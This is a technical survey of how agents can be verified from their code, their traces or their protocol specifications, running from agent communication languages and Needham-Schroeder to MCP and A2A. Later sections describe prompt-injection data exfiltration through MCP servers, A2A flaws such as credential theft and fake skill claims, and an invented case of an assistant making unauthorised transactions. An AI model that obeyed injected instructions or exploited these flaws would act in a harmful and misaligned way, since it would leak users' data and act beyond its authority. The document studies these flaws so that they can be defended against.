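# Verifying an Agent from Its Internals, Its Observable Behaviour or Its Specification

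## What a verifier can know about an agent, and when

Agent verification means checking whether a software agent has some stated property. A software agent is a program that acts for a person or an organisation and chooses its own actions, for example when bidding in an auction, booking a flight or answering customers. The verifier is whoever does the checking, such as a user, a trading partner, an auditor, a regulator or another agent. The property may be narrow (the agent never spends more than 500 euros) or broad (the agent follows all the rules of a market).

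What a verifier can conclude about an agent depends mostly on what information it has. Internals are the agent's code, memory and running state, plus the model weights if the agent contains a neural network (the learned numbers that determine how the network turns input into output). Observable behaviour is the messages and actions that a given observer can record. A trace is the ordered record of events from one run. The specification is the published rules of a language or protocol, which define what its messages mean and what conduct it allows. An agent complies when its conduct satisfies the specification, and it matters a good deal whether it does so in one run or in every possible run.

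Researchers met this problem around 2000, when they expected software agents to start trading on behalf of rival companies. In *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, Venkatraman and Singh pointed out that a protocol on the Internet has to work among agents whose internal designs nobody else knows. Any of them may break the protocol, and it is of little use if no one can tell. In *A Computational Logic-based System for Specification and Verification of Agent Interaction*, Alberti defines an "open" agent society in the usual way, as one whose members behave unpredictably, need not share goals, and have an internal architecture that outsiders can neither know nor observe. Often anyone may join. An auction site that accepts bidding programs from anyone is an example.

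### Stating a property exactly

Take the rule "a bidder who wins pays". To check it, a verifier needs a version with no slack in it, and the common tool is linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed for verifying programs in 1977. The logic treats a run as a sequence of states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. In each state a simple statement such as *wins* or *pays* is either true or false. Temporal operators then build statements about the whole sequence:

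- **Always p**, written □p: p is true now and in every later state.
- **Eventually p**, written ◇p: p is true now or in at least one later state.
- **p until q**, written p U q: q is true now or at some later state, and p is true in every state before that one.

"Until" is the basic operator of the three. "Eventually p" means "true until p", and "always p" means "not eventually not p". The formula p U q requires q to happen at some point, but someone who writes "the seller does not ship until the buyer pays" usually wants to allow for a buyer who never pays and a seller who never ships. That reading needs the weak until, p W q, which is true if p U q is true or if p stays true forever.

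The auction rule becomes □(wins → ◇pays), which means that at every point in the run, if the bidder wins, the bidder pays then or later. The rule has no deadline, so a bidder who has not paid after ten years has not yet broken it. It is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens, and no finite trace can show its violation. Adding a three-day deadline, □(wins → ◇≤3 pays), turns it into a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens, and a finite trace can show any violation. The subscript, which counts days, is an extension of the basic logic. A bidder who wins two lots and then pays once satisfies both formulas, so a careful drafter would number the lots and require a payment for each.

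### Guerin and Pitt's three types

In 2002 Frank Guerin and Jeremy Pitt sorted the verification of such properties into three types, by the information available and when the check takes place. They had electronic markets in mind, where agents might enter legally binding contracts. In a later chapter, *Verification and Compliance Testing* (2003), they asked which communication languages allow any checking when agents' internals stay private.

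| Type | Information needed | Stage | Form of the conclusion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1: prove that an agent will always comply | The agent's internals and the specification | Design time, before the agent goes to work | This agent complies in every possible run | Whether the program at work is the one inspected; whether the assumptions about its surroundings are true |
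| Type 2: check compliance by observation | A trace and the specification | Run time, while the agent works, or later from logs | This agent has complied, or has broken a rule, in this run so far | Later runs; events the observer could not record |
| Type 3: prove properties of the protocol | The specification alone | Design time | If every agent complies, the property holds | Whether any actual agent complies |

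For a Type 1 check of the three-day payment rule, the verifier needs the bidder's program. The verifier uses model checking, an exhaustive automatic search of the program's possible states, to look for a state in which the agent has won and three days have passed without payment. If there is none, the bidder will always pay on time, including in future auctions. This proof depends on assumptions, such as that the bank carries out the transfers it receives. The owner must also hand over the code, and a rival who reads it can probably work out the highest price the agent will offer. Alberti leaves Type 1 out of the thesis because agents' internals are generally not accessible in an open society.

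Type 2 needs no such disclosure. The auctioneer announces the winner on Monday and watches for a payment until Thursday. If the money arrives by then, the bidder has complied for that lot. Otherwise, the trace is evidence that the bidder broke the rule. A program that runs this check live is called a monitor. Chesani (2007) notes in *Specification, Execution and Verification of Interaction Protocols* that the check can also run later, on stored logs. But a hundred paid lots do not prove that the bidder will pay for the next one, since its code may default on anything above 1,000 euros and no lot so far has cost that much. The auctioneer also cannot verify compliance if the payment goes through a bank whose records it cannot see, because the payment will be missing from its trace.

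Type 3 verification takes the rules as premises and derives what follows from them, without considering any particular agent. "A bidder who wins pays" is one of these premises, so proving it would be trivial, and the verifier is interested in its consequences instead. Suppose the market has a second rule that a seller does not ship before payment, written (¬ships) W pays. The payment rule implies that sellers receive the money for every sale within three days, but only if bidders comply. The shipping rule implies that no seller ships and goes unpaid, which holds as long as sellers comply, even if bidders do not.

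In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, no bidder can gain by misstating what the item is worth to them. The proof assumes that the winner has to pay. If winners could walk away, a bidder could bid absurdly high at no cost, wait to see the price, and pay only if it was a bargain.

A Type 3 result therefore holds only under a condition that Type 1 or Type 2 verification has to establish. Type 1 would establish it for all runs, Type 2 only for the recorded run. A market whose members keep their designs private can use only Type 3 before trading and Type 2 during it. Alberti's thesis covers this combination. Its SCIFF proof procedure checks observed behaviour against the rules, and an extension, g-SCIFF, proves properties of the rules.

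Chesani argues for Type 2 on grounds other than secrecy. Protocols for complex, mixed systems must leave participants some freedom, because overly strict rules risk being useless. Once participants have that freedom, someone has to separate the compliant interactions from the non-compliant ones.

A verifier cannot check a rule about something that the available information does not contain. For example, a trace of messages does not contain an agent's internal beliefs, so it cannot show whether the agent follows a rule to assert only what it believes. This is why researchers disagreed about languages that define messages by the speaker's mental state.

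### The parts of a language-model agent, and who sees them

Guerin and Pitt could treat an agent's internals as a single program with one owner. Most agents today have several parts, often owned by different companies. In *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a public database of deployed agents, Casper, Bailey and colleagues recorded components such as the base model, the way the system implements reasoning, and the tools it uses. They found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do and much less about safety. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used products in three groups: chat assistants with tools, browser agents and enterprise agents.

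An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program called the scaffold assembles the model's input, known as the context, from standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, notes from earlier work, and passages fetched from a store of documents. The scaffold sends the context to the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a request to use a tool, such as a payment service, the scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the scaffold ends the loop. The scaffold also exchanges messages with other agents, much as it does with tools.

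A bidding agent like this could implement the payment rule in its scaffold or in its model. If a line of scaffold code pays whenever a win notice arrives, a verifier with that code could do a fairly conventional Type 1 check and ignore the model, provided that nothing the model writes can cancel the payment. If the model has to request the payment instead, the agent's conduct depends on the weights, which usually only the vendor holds.

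Suppose a firm writes its own scaffold and rents the model from a vendor. The parties then see roughly this:

| Part | Model vendor | Firm that builds on the model | User | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, activations, training data | Yes | No | No | Seldom |
| Scaffold and system prompt | Only the text sent to the model | Yes | No | If the firm discloses them |
| Document store and memory | Only the passages sent to the model | Yes | Only what the user put in | If the firm discloses them |
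| Tool calls and their results | The model's requests, and results sent back to it | Yes, if the firm keeps logs | What the screen displays, and the effects | Logs that others hand over |
| Other agents | Messages that reach the model | Messages exchanged | Usually nothing | Messages in those logs |

No party sees everything. The vendor, for example, may see the model request a payment but never learn whether the payment went through. In a closed vendor agent, the scaffold also runs on the vendor's servers, so the firm can't see most of what its column lists and sees little more than a user does.

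Auditors classify their access to a system as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Most current third-party evaluations work this way, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Grey-box access adds part of the internals. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) include the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced, some of its activations (the intermediate values inside the network), and the ability to train the model further on one's own data. With white-box access, an auditor can read, and usually alter, everything: weights, activations and code. For a model, this includes gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the output.

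Charnock and colleagues separate information about a model from access to it. In their scheme, a company at the lowest level of disclosure about deployment shares the system prompt and a description of the model's permissions, tools and scaffolds. It shares the scaffold's full architecture only at the highest level. An auditor could therefore have white-box access to a model and still not know how the agent built on it works. They also treat time separately. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week before release, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

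*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" differently, to describe the position of the deploying firm, which has logs, prompts, the document store and tool records but no model internals. The firm has partial access to the agent but only black-box access to the model inside it, so the two uses conflict less than they seem to. It helps to say each time whether the term describes access to the agent or to the model.

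Dehghantanha and Homayoun follow an invented incident through all three positions. A financial advisory firm deploys an assistant built on a vendor's model, with a tool that executes transactions behind a set of policy checks. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training examples, a corrupted entry in the document store, hostile instructions hidden in text the model read, a model update, or a weakness in the tool's authorisation. The vendor, which has the weights and the fine-tuning data, links the steering to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm establishes that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that its policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can show that the behaviour was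 systematic, but not whether its cause lay in the model or in the inputs. Because the case is invented, these confidence levels are the researchers' judgement, not measurements. They also warn that the vendor's methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models, so the results are indicators rather than proof.

The evidence can also be lost or go out of date. The exact context that the model received usually disappears after the request unless somebody logged it, and a document store changes as its owner adds and removes entries. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic logging, which should at least leave firms with more records. The weights last much longer, but a vendor can replace the model without telling anyone. In the invented case, the regulator saves transcripts and the reported version number, then learns that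 the vendor has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation as a remedy. This is a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration and stored documents that produced it. A Type 1 proof needs a similar link, because the auctioneer who has seen a proof that a certain bidding program always pays still has to know that this program is placing the bids.

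## What the language specification alone can settle

A verifier who has only the published rules of a language or protocol can ask, before any agent runs, whether the rules define compliance in terms that somebody could check. If they do not, neither a trace nor the agent's full source code will help. The verifier can also ask what follows if every agent complies, which is Type 3 verification.

### Messages defined by what the sender believes

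Researchers designed the first general languages for software agents in the 1990s. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came first, and the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, followed with a similar language in 1997. Both rest on speech-act theory, the philosophical view that speaking is a kind of action by which a speaker tries to change what a hearer thinks. A message therefore has a content and a label for the kind of act, such as "inform" or "request". FIPA defined the labels through conditions on the sender's mental state. An agent i may send "inform φ" to an agent j only if

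Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Bᵢφ means that the sender i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that the receiver j already believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that j at least leans one way. So the sender must believe what it asserts (Bᵢφ, the sincerity condition) and must not think that the receiver already has a view on φ. FIPA also states the effect the sender wants, Bⱼφ, but the receiver remains free to disbelieve the message.

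KQML's equivalent, "tell", involves even more mental states. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) reproduces a 1994 definition in which the sender must believe X and know that the receiver wants to know whether the sender believes X. The receiver must intend to find this out.

Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, defines the conformance problem as deciding whether a given program respects a language's semantics whenever it uses the language. Checking that messages have the right form is trivial. To check that the program respects their meaning, Wooldridge treats the condition that the semantics places on the sender as a specification, which turns the problem into ordinary program verification. The verifier has to show that the program believes φ whenever it sends "inform φ".

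The proof could not begin because nobody knew how to attribute FIPA's beliefs and intentions to an arbitrary program. A program has variables and a current line, and the standard has no rule for which combinations of these count as believing that an item is in stock. Vieira and colleagues give the example of old software wrapped in an agent so that it can exchange KQML messages. Even if the owner disclosed all the code, the verifier would still have no definition of belief to apply to it.

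One option is to define belief for a single programming language. In AgentSpeak, a language for writing agents, each agent keeps an explicit list of facts called its belief base. Vieira and colleagues build on a precise definition of what it means for an AgentSpeak agent to believe something, which lets them state exactly how an incoming message changes the agent. They acknowledge that, formally, the approach covers only AgentSpeak agents. This is a drawback for a market that accepts bidding programs from anyone, since it can hardly require them all to be written in AgentSpeak.

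### Knowledge as a fact about program states

Wooldridge's own repair works for programs in most languages. It replaces belief with knowledge, and takes the definition of knowledge from the theory of distributed computing. A program's local state is its current line together with the values of its variables. A global state is the list of all the agents' local states at one moment. If an agent's local state is the same at two moments, the agent cannot tell them apart. The agent then knows φ at a given moment, written Kᵢφ, if φ is true at every moment of the run that it cannot tell apart from that one. The rule for "inform" becomes

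doᵢ(inform φ) → Kᵢφ

so an agent may send the message only when it knows the content. The program need not store φ anywhere or make any use of it.

A small program with two variables shows what a verifier needs in order to apply this rule. Suppose that a shop's agent runs every morning, and that the stock on the shelf changes only in the afternoon:

```
0: count := number of units on the shelf
1: reply := (count > 0)
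2: if reply then inform(the item is in stock)
3: wait until the next morning, then go to 0
```

This is the counting program. The guessing program is identical except that line 0 is `count := 1`, so it never checks the shelf. On a morning with three units in stock, both programs send the same true message.

The counting program is then at line 2 with count = 3. Whenever it is in that local state, three units are on the shelf, so it knows that the item is in stock and may report this. The guessing program is at line 2 with count = 1 every morning, even when the shelf is empty. It therefore does not know that the item is in stock, and its message breaks the rule even on days when the message is true. The two programs produce identical traces until the shelf is first empty, so until then they can be told apart only by their code.

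Strictly, the verifier needs more than the program of the agent it is checking, because the global states that can occur depend on everything else in the system. Wooldridge's method derives a logical theory from the programs of all the agents together. That suits a company checking its own agents, but in an open market the verifier would have to ask for every competitor's code.

Wooldridge demonstrates the method on a program with one variable, x. The program counts from 5 to 7, promises not to announce "x is greater than 6" before x reaches 7, and then announces it. The proof needs only the principle that a program knows the values of its own variables. The language also has a "commit" message, by which an agent guarantees to do something before a condition φ becomes true. According to the accompanying text, the agent need never act if φ never comes true. The formula is stricter because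 it negates "no action W φ", where W is the weak until. "No action W φ" is true of a run in which neither the action nor φ ever happens, so its negation is false of that run. If φ never comes true, an agent that never acts would comply with the text but violate the formula. Mistakes like this are easy to make, and they leave a standard with two definitions of compliance.

Requiring knowledge instead of belief lets outside observers prove some breaches. An agent can believe something false but cannot know it, so any false "inform" breaks Wooldridge's rule, and anyone who can inspect the shelf can show that the statement was false. An honest agent also breaks the rule if a faulty sensor leads it to report something false.

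### Messages as public commitments

In 1998, Munindar Singh proposed defining a message by its public effect on who owes what to whom, rather than by agents' mental states. *Modelling Interactions via Commitments and Expectations* (Torroni, Yolum and colleagues, 2009) summarises the criticism that a semantics of mental states restricts how people may build their agents and makes it hard for an external observer to judge whether an exchange of messages conforms.

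A commitment has the form C(x, y, G, p). The debtor x owes it to the creditor y to bring about the condition p, within a context G, such as the marketplace whose rules apply. Torroni and colleagues leave out the context and write C(x, y, p). They add a conditional form, CC(x, y, p, q): if p comes true, x becomes committed to bring about q. If q happens first, the conditional commitment simply ends. Singh defined six operations:

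| Operation | Who performs it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The commitment comes into force |
| Discharge | Debtor | The debtor has done what it promised, and the commitment ends |
| Cancel | Debtor | The debtor withdraws, usually taking on another commitment as compensation |
| Release | Creditor | The creditor lets the debtor off |
| Assign | Creditor | A new creditor takes the old one's place |
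| Delegate | Debtor | A new debtor takes the old one's place |

A market has to restrict cancelling, because if debtors could cancel whenever they liked and owe nothing for it, no agent would ever be in breach. Torroni and colleagues leave those restrictions to each application.

NetBill, a 1995 protocol for selling cheap digital goods such as journal articles, shows how commitments work in practice. When a merchant sends a price quote, it conditionally commits to send the goods if the customer promises to pay, and to send a receipt if the customer pays. When the customer requests the goods, it commits to pay if they arrive. An agent follows the protocol if it discharges its unconditional commitments, and anyone who sees the messages can track these commitments. The order of messages also matters less. NetBill's original specification requires the customer to ask for the price first, but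 in the commitment version a customer who doesn't care about the price can start by requesting the goods, and everyone still knows what each side has committed to do.

"Inform" fits this scheme less well, because an assertion promises no action. Alberti defines it so that the sender is responsible to the receiver for the truth of the content. An impartial party with a knowledge base that can decide the matter is supposed to verify that truth. If the market has no such party, Alberti suggests attaching no obligation to "inform" and letting the receiver decide whom to trust.

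| Meaning of "inform P" | P is false, and the sender honestly believes it | P is true, and the sender believes it is false | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender believes P (FIPA, KQML) | Complies | Breach | The agent's internals, and a definition of belief that fits them |
| The sender knows P (Wooldridge) | Breach | Breach, if its state leaves P open | The code of the whole system, though a false P proves a breach without it |
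| The sender is answerable for P (commitments) | Breach | Complies | The messages, and an independent source on whether P is true |

Commitments are clearly the better choice for trade between strangers, where payments and deliveries leave records, but they do not cover sincerity. A seller who believes that a painting is a forgery but sells it as genuine has complied if it turns out to be genuine. There is also usually no independent source for checking statements such as "I cannot go above 500 euros", which may be the ones that matter most in a negotiation. The sincerity that FIPA tried to specify is a real property, even if FIPA could not say how to check it, and experiments now test whether a language model believes what it writes.

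### What follows if everyone complies

Once the rules concern observable events, a verifier can work out their consequences by computer. SCIFF, which Alberti's thesis describes, is a language for such rules with a proof procedure to match. It has three basic expressions. H(e, T) means that event e happened at time T, E(e, T) that the rules expect e at time T, and EN(e, T) that they expect e not to happen. A rule connects events to expectations. The auction's three-day payment rule would read

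H(win(Bidder, Lot), T) → E(pay(Bidder, Lot), T₁) ∧ T₁ ≤ T + 3

and because the lot appears on both sides, one payment can't cover two wins. A rule may offer alternatives, in which case SCIFF keeps several sets of expectations open. It adds each new event to the history and marks expectations as fulfilled or violated, and the history complies if at least one set comes out entirely fulfilled.

The extension g-SCIFF uses the same machinery to generate histories that satisfy the rules, as Type 3 verification requires, without taking a history as input. To test whether a property is true of every compliant history, the verifier uses g-SCIFF to look for a compliant history in which the property is false. If g-SCIFF generates one, the property fails, because Alberti's colleagues proved that g-SCIFF is sound, meaning that every history it generates complies with the rules. They had not proved it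 complete, so when it finds nothing, a counterexample may still exist.

In NetBill, the merchant sends the customer the encrypted goods, and the customer replies with a payment order. The merchant endorses the order, attaches the decryption key and forwards both to the NetBill server. The server transfers the money and returns a signed result. The merchant then sends the customer a receipt containing the key. The property to verify is that the merchant receives the money if and only if the customer receives the goods. In terms of messages, the server issues a signed result if and only if the merchant sends both the encrypted file and the receipt.

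Alberti used g-SCIFF to search for a compliant history that violates this property and found none, but notes in the thesis that this is not a proof. Torroni and colleagues report that Chesani's 2007 thesis proved the property automatically. A reader can also prove it by hand from the ten rules they print. Suppose the server has issued a signed result. The rules allow a signed result only after an endorsed order, an endorsed order only after a payment order, and a payment order only after a delivery, so the customer has the encrypted file. Another rule requires the merchant to follow a signed result with a receipt, so the customer also gets the key. Conversely, the rules allow a receipt only after a signed result, so no customer gets the key unless the merchant has the money.

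Alberti also deleted the rule that a receipt must follow a signed result and ran the search again. This time g-SCIFF produced a history in which the customer pays, the server confirms, and the merchant sends no key. A designer can use such a test to find out whether a property of the protocol depends on a particular rule.

The proof covers less than its wording suggests. The receipt rule has no deadline, so a merchant who keeps delaying the key has not yet broken it. The formulas also treat the encrypted file as the goods, so a merchant who encrypts the wrong article still satisfies all of them.

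### A protocol that fails although everyone obeys it

The Needham-Schroeder protocol (1978) lets two parties, A and B, confirm each other's identity over a network that they do not trust. Each has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. Each also invents a nonce, a random number for one-time use. In the shortened form that Alberti analyses, the protocol has three messages:

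1. A sends B its own name and its nonce Nᴬ, encrypted for B.
2. B sends A both Nᴬ and its own nonce Nᴮ, encrypted for A.
3. A sends B the nonce Nᴮ, encrypted for B.

Only B could have read Nᴬ in the opening message, so when Nᴬ comes back, A concludes that B is at the other end. B reasons in the same way when Nᴮ comes back. The argument looks sound, and it stood for eighteen years until Gavin Lowe found the flaw in 1996. Suppose that A starts an ordinary conversation with a third party, I:

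1. A sends I its name and Nᴬ, encrypted for I.
2. I decrypts this, encrypts it again for B, and sends it to B as if it were A.
3. B replies with Nᴬ and Nᴮ, encrypted for A.
4. I cannot read the reply, but passes it on to A.
5. A takes it for I's reply and returns Nᴮ, encrypted for I.
6. I decrypts Nᴮ and sends it to B, encrypted for B.

B now believes it is talking to A, but it is talking to I. A and B have followed every rule, and in Alberti's formal version so has I, because the rules there let an opening message carry any agent's name. A monitor that compared these six messages with the rules would always report full compliance. If a rule against using another agent's name were added, a monitor that knew the true origin of each message could catch I, but B runs the protocol because it doesn't know where messages come from.

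Type 3 verification does find the flaw. Alberti defined what it means for B to trust that it is talking to A, then used g-SCIFF to search for a compliant history in which B has that trust but is wrong. To keep the search small, Alberti limited it to three agents and seven time steps and fixed the times of two of the messages. The search found Lowe's attack. Since g-SCIFF is sound, this shows that authentication is not a property of the protocol.

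Lowe repaired the protocol by adding B's name to the second message. A, who expects an answer from I, then sees B's name and stops. The repaired protocol is now a textbook case. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026) uses it as its model for authentication, taking it from the examples that come with Tamarin, a current protocol verifier. According to *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025), Tamarin covers any number of parties running the protocol at once, rather than only three, against an attacker who controls the whole network, and it has proved effective on 5G and payment cards. The attacker in its models cannot exploit timing or weaknesses in the encryption itself.

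### The protocols of language-model agents

Two protocols now carry much of the traffic of language-model agents. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents with tools and data. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different organisations could find each other and delegate tasks without revealing their internal workings. Both specifications state duties in the usual terms of Internet standards, with MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation and MAY for an option. Neither uses FIPA's beliefs and intentions or Singh's commitments.

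Formal analysis of the protocols came after they were in wide use. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) modelled the agent that hands out tasks and the life cycle of a task, and defined 30 properties in temporal logic, but left checking them against real code to future work. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) described the formal verification of MCP as a largely open problem, and *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) still found no fully formal threat model for it. Two larger analyses appeared later in 2026.

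In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered MCP, A2A and three smaller protocols. With machine help, they extracted the clauses of each specification into records that link back to the source text. A compiler turned the records into models in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its states and the actions that change them. The model checker TLC then searched each model for a state that violates a security property, checking one property at a time. The models are small. The MCP model has three sessions, three tools and eight messages, and the search stops after twelve operations. As with g-SCIFF, a counterexample is stronger evidence than a pass, because a pass holds only within those bounds.

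The team ran whichever of its eleven checks applied to each protocol and recorded 35 failures. MCP failed all ten of its applicable checks, and A2A failed six of ten. In one MCP counterexample, a session opens and closes but its credential stays valid, with no attacker involved. In A2A, an agent that has received a limited permission can pass on a wider one, because the specification sets no limits on delegation. Many of the properties checked are ones that Zheng and colleagues think a protocol should have but that its designers never promised. They count a failure as a violation of the protocol only where it breaches a MUST.

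The results on combined protocols are more informative. Zheng and colleagues joined the models in eight pairs and checked 43 security obligations across the joins, of which 30 failed. A case from the security firm Snyk shows how such a failure can happen. An agent uses one MCP server to fetch a web page and another to read local files. The page contains a hidden instruction, which the agent obeys by reading a private file and sending the contents out through the first server. Every message is valid, and neither server does anything wrong. The attack breaks no rule, because no specification forbids text from the web from authorising the reading of a file. Lowe's attack had the same structure, with a party in the middle carrying material between two proper conversations.

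Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, studied version 1.0.0 of A2A alone and set a stricter test. They assumed that every party, the attacker included, satisfies every MUST and SHOULD and switches on every optional safeguard. A flaw counted only if it defeated a security goal that the specification itself states. Language models broke the text into 929 statements and built from them a model with 37 states and 76 transitions, with people checking the result between stages. Further runs searched the model for attacks. After removing a duplicate and four false alarms, the researchers confirmed eleven flaws, and they examined three in detail:

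- **Borrowed context.** A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, and the agent that serves them remembers what happened in that context. Tasks have an owner but contexts do not. A client that learns another client's identifier can add a task of its own, receive answers based on the other's history, and plant misleading material there. The attacker does have to learn the identifier first, which may be hard if identifiers are long and random.
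- **Lost identity.** A user delegates a task to agent A, which passes it to B, which passes it to C. C needs a credential and sends a request back up the chain. Each agent knows only its immediate caller, so the user sees a request that seems to come from A and cannot tell who wants the credential. If B is malicious, it can keep the credential as it passes through and use it again.
- **Unproven skills.** An agent advertises its skills on a public card. Nobody has to verify them, so a fully compliant agent can claim a skill it lacks, collect confidential data along with the task, and return invented results.

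The team wrote separate models of these three flaws for the checkers Alloy and TLC. The checkers found a counterexample in each model even with A2A's existing protections included, and found none once the researchers added the missing mechanism. Their remedy for lost identity is a signed record of who started the chain and who has handled the task since, an idea similar to Lowe's extra name.

An A2A agent's card of skills makes a claim, much like FIPA's "inform", but FIPA required the sender to believe the claim and A2A does not. A2A lets agents sign their cards, which proves who made the claim, but the specification makes nobody responsible for whether the claim is true.

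The weak point of this work is the translation of the English specification into a formal model. Lotfi and colleagues tested their pipeline on 14 older protocols for which experts had already written the correct state machines, and it recovered 210 of 297 transitions. Nobody has such a reference for A2A, so a flaw that depends on a missed transition would go unnoticed. People did check each of the eleven flaws against the text. The formal model also clearly helped, because when the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification, it proposed nine attacks, and all nine broke some rule. The reported F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, is less informative. With a precision of 73.3%, it implies a recall of 100%, so it doesn't count any flaws that the pipeline never proposed.

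The two analyses also disagree about whether A2A attests capabilities. Zheng and colleagues pass it on this property, but Lotfi and colleagues list unattested skills among its flaws. Perhaps Zheng's team accepted a signed card as enough, while Lotfi's wanted evidence that the skills are real. The value of a Type 3 result is limited by the property someone chose to specify.

### Agents that do not comply

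All of these results assume that every agent complies with the specification, and there is already evidence that some do not. MCP's specification requires servers to sanitise tool output so that hostile text does not reach the model. Zheng and colleagues sent five texts with hidden instructions through the official software kit for building MCP servers, and all five came out unchanged. Three official example servers let through another eleven. A proof that assumed sanitised output could be valid and still not protect anyone using this software. It is also unclear what would count as complying with this rule. Sanitising input to a database has a definite meaning because the dangerous characters are known, but any ordinary English sentence might be an instruction to a language model.

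Extending the guarantee to an actual program requires showing that the program behaves as the model does. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* describes the method, code-level refinement, which carries security properties over from a protocol model to an implementation. It requires the implementation's code, so it is Type 1 verification again. Without the code, the verifier has to watch the agents, and the current protocols make that harder than it should be. *AgentRFC* (2026) notes that MCP has no mandatory audit trail and A2A specifies no audit obligations, so whoever runs the agents decides whether a usable trace exists.

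After Alberti deleted the receipt rule from the NetBill specification, g-SCIFF produced a history in which the customer pays and never gets the key. The same history occurs if the rule stays in the specification and the merchant ignores it.

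## What watching a running agent can settle

If a merchant takes a customer's money and never sends the key, the customer can find evidence of this in their own record of messages, without access to the merchant's code. Checking such records is Type 2 verification. Costantini (2020) argues in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* that checks before deployment fall short for agents that keep learning and for systems that agents may join or leave at any time, so Type 2 verification is sometimes the only kind available. But a record is always finite, while most rules cover everything an agent will ever do, and it may lack events that only other parties saw.

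### From a rule to a monitor

A monitor reads a trace event by event, and after each event it has to return a verdict on a run that is not over. "True" and "false" are not enough for this. If an agent has so far neither received an approval nor made a payment, it has not broken the rule "no payment before approval", but it still could. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts. For a formula φ and a finite trace u, the verdict is

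- **satisfied** if φ is true of every infinite continuation of u,
- **violated** if φ is false of every infinite continuation of u,
- **undecided** if φ is true of some continuations and false of others.

The first two verdicts are final, because they already take every possible future into account.

For an agent that buys things on behalf of a firm, the rule is (¬pay) W approve, with the weak until. Its monitor starts at "undecided" and works like this:

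| Current verdict | Next event | New verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Neither payment nor approval | Undecided |
| Undecided | Approval | Satisfied |
| Undecided | Payment without approval | Violated |
| Satisfied or violated | Anything | Unchanged |

If the agent searches for a flight, receives an approval and pays, the verdicts are undecided, satisfied, satisfied. If it searches and then pays, they are undecided, violated, and a later approval does not change the verdict. Bauer and colleagues derive the same machine for the rule that a C++ program must not start a thread before it has finished initialising. They use the strong until, so their rule also requires initialisation to happen eventually. The monitor is the same because the two versions disagree only about runs in which neither event ever happens, and no finite trace is enough to identify such a run.

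The formula restricts only what happens before the first approval. Once that approval arrives, the monitor stops checking, so even after a verdict of "satisfied" the agent could make many payments that nobody approved. A firm that wants an approval for every payment has to number the payments, like the lots in the auction. A monitor for that rule can return "violated" but never "satisfied", because there may always be another payment.

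One can draw a three-state machine by hand. For longer formulas, Bauer and colleagues give a general construction, implemented in the software package *LTL3 Tools*. It starts from two Büchi automata, machines that accept or reject infinite traces. The first accepts traces that satisfy φ, and the second accepts traces that violate it. The construction marks a state as a dead end if its machine can accept nothing from there. When a finite trace leads the first machine only to dead ends, no continuation satisfies φ, and the verdict is "violated". When it leads the second machine only to dead ends, the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise it is "undecided". The construction then merges the two machines and removes redundant states. For the C++ rule, this reduces four states to three.

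The resulting monitor gives a verdict at the earliest event that justifies one, but in the worst case its size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Bauer and colleagues avoid the second exponential by computing part of the monitor only as the run proceeds.

A verifier who builds a separate monitor for each rule can miss a violation. Suppose one rule requires an order to be delivered eventually, another forbids its delivery after a cancellation, and the customer cancels before the goods arrive. Each rule could still be satisfied on its own, so both monitors return "undecided". But no continuation satisfies both rules, so a single monitor for the combined formula would return "violated" at once. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, show how to evaluate a compound formula from its parts by keeping the whole set of traces that settle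 each part, not just a verdict. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle.

### Safety, liveness and monitorability

The standard definitions of safety and liveness come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, who treat a property P as a set of infinite traces. P is a safety property if every trace that violates it does so irreparably at some identifiable point:

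σ ∉ P → ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ is the first i states of the trace σ, and β is any infinite continuation. P is a liveness property if every finite trace α can still turn out well:

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

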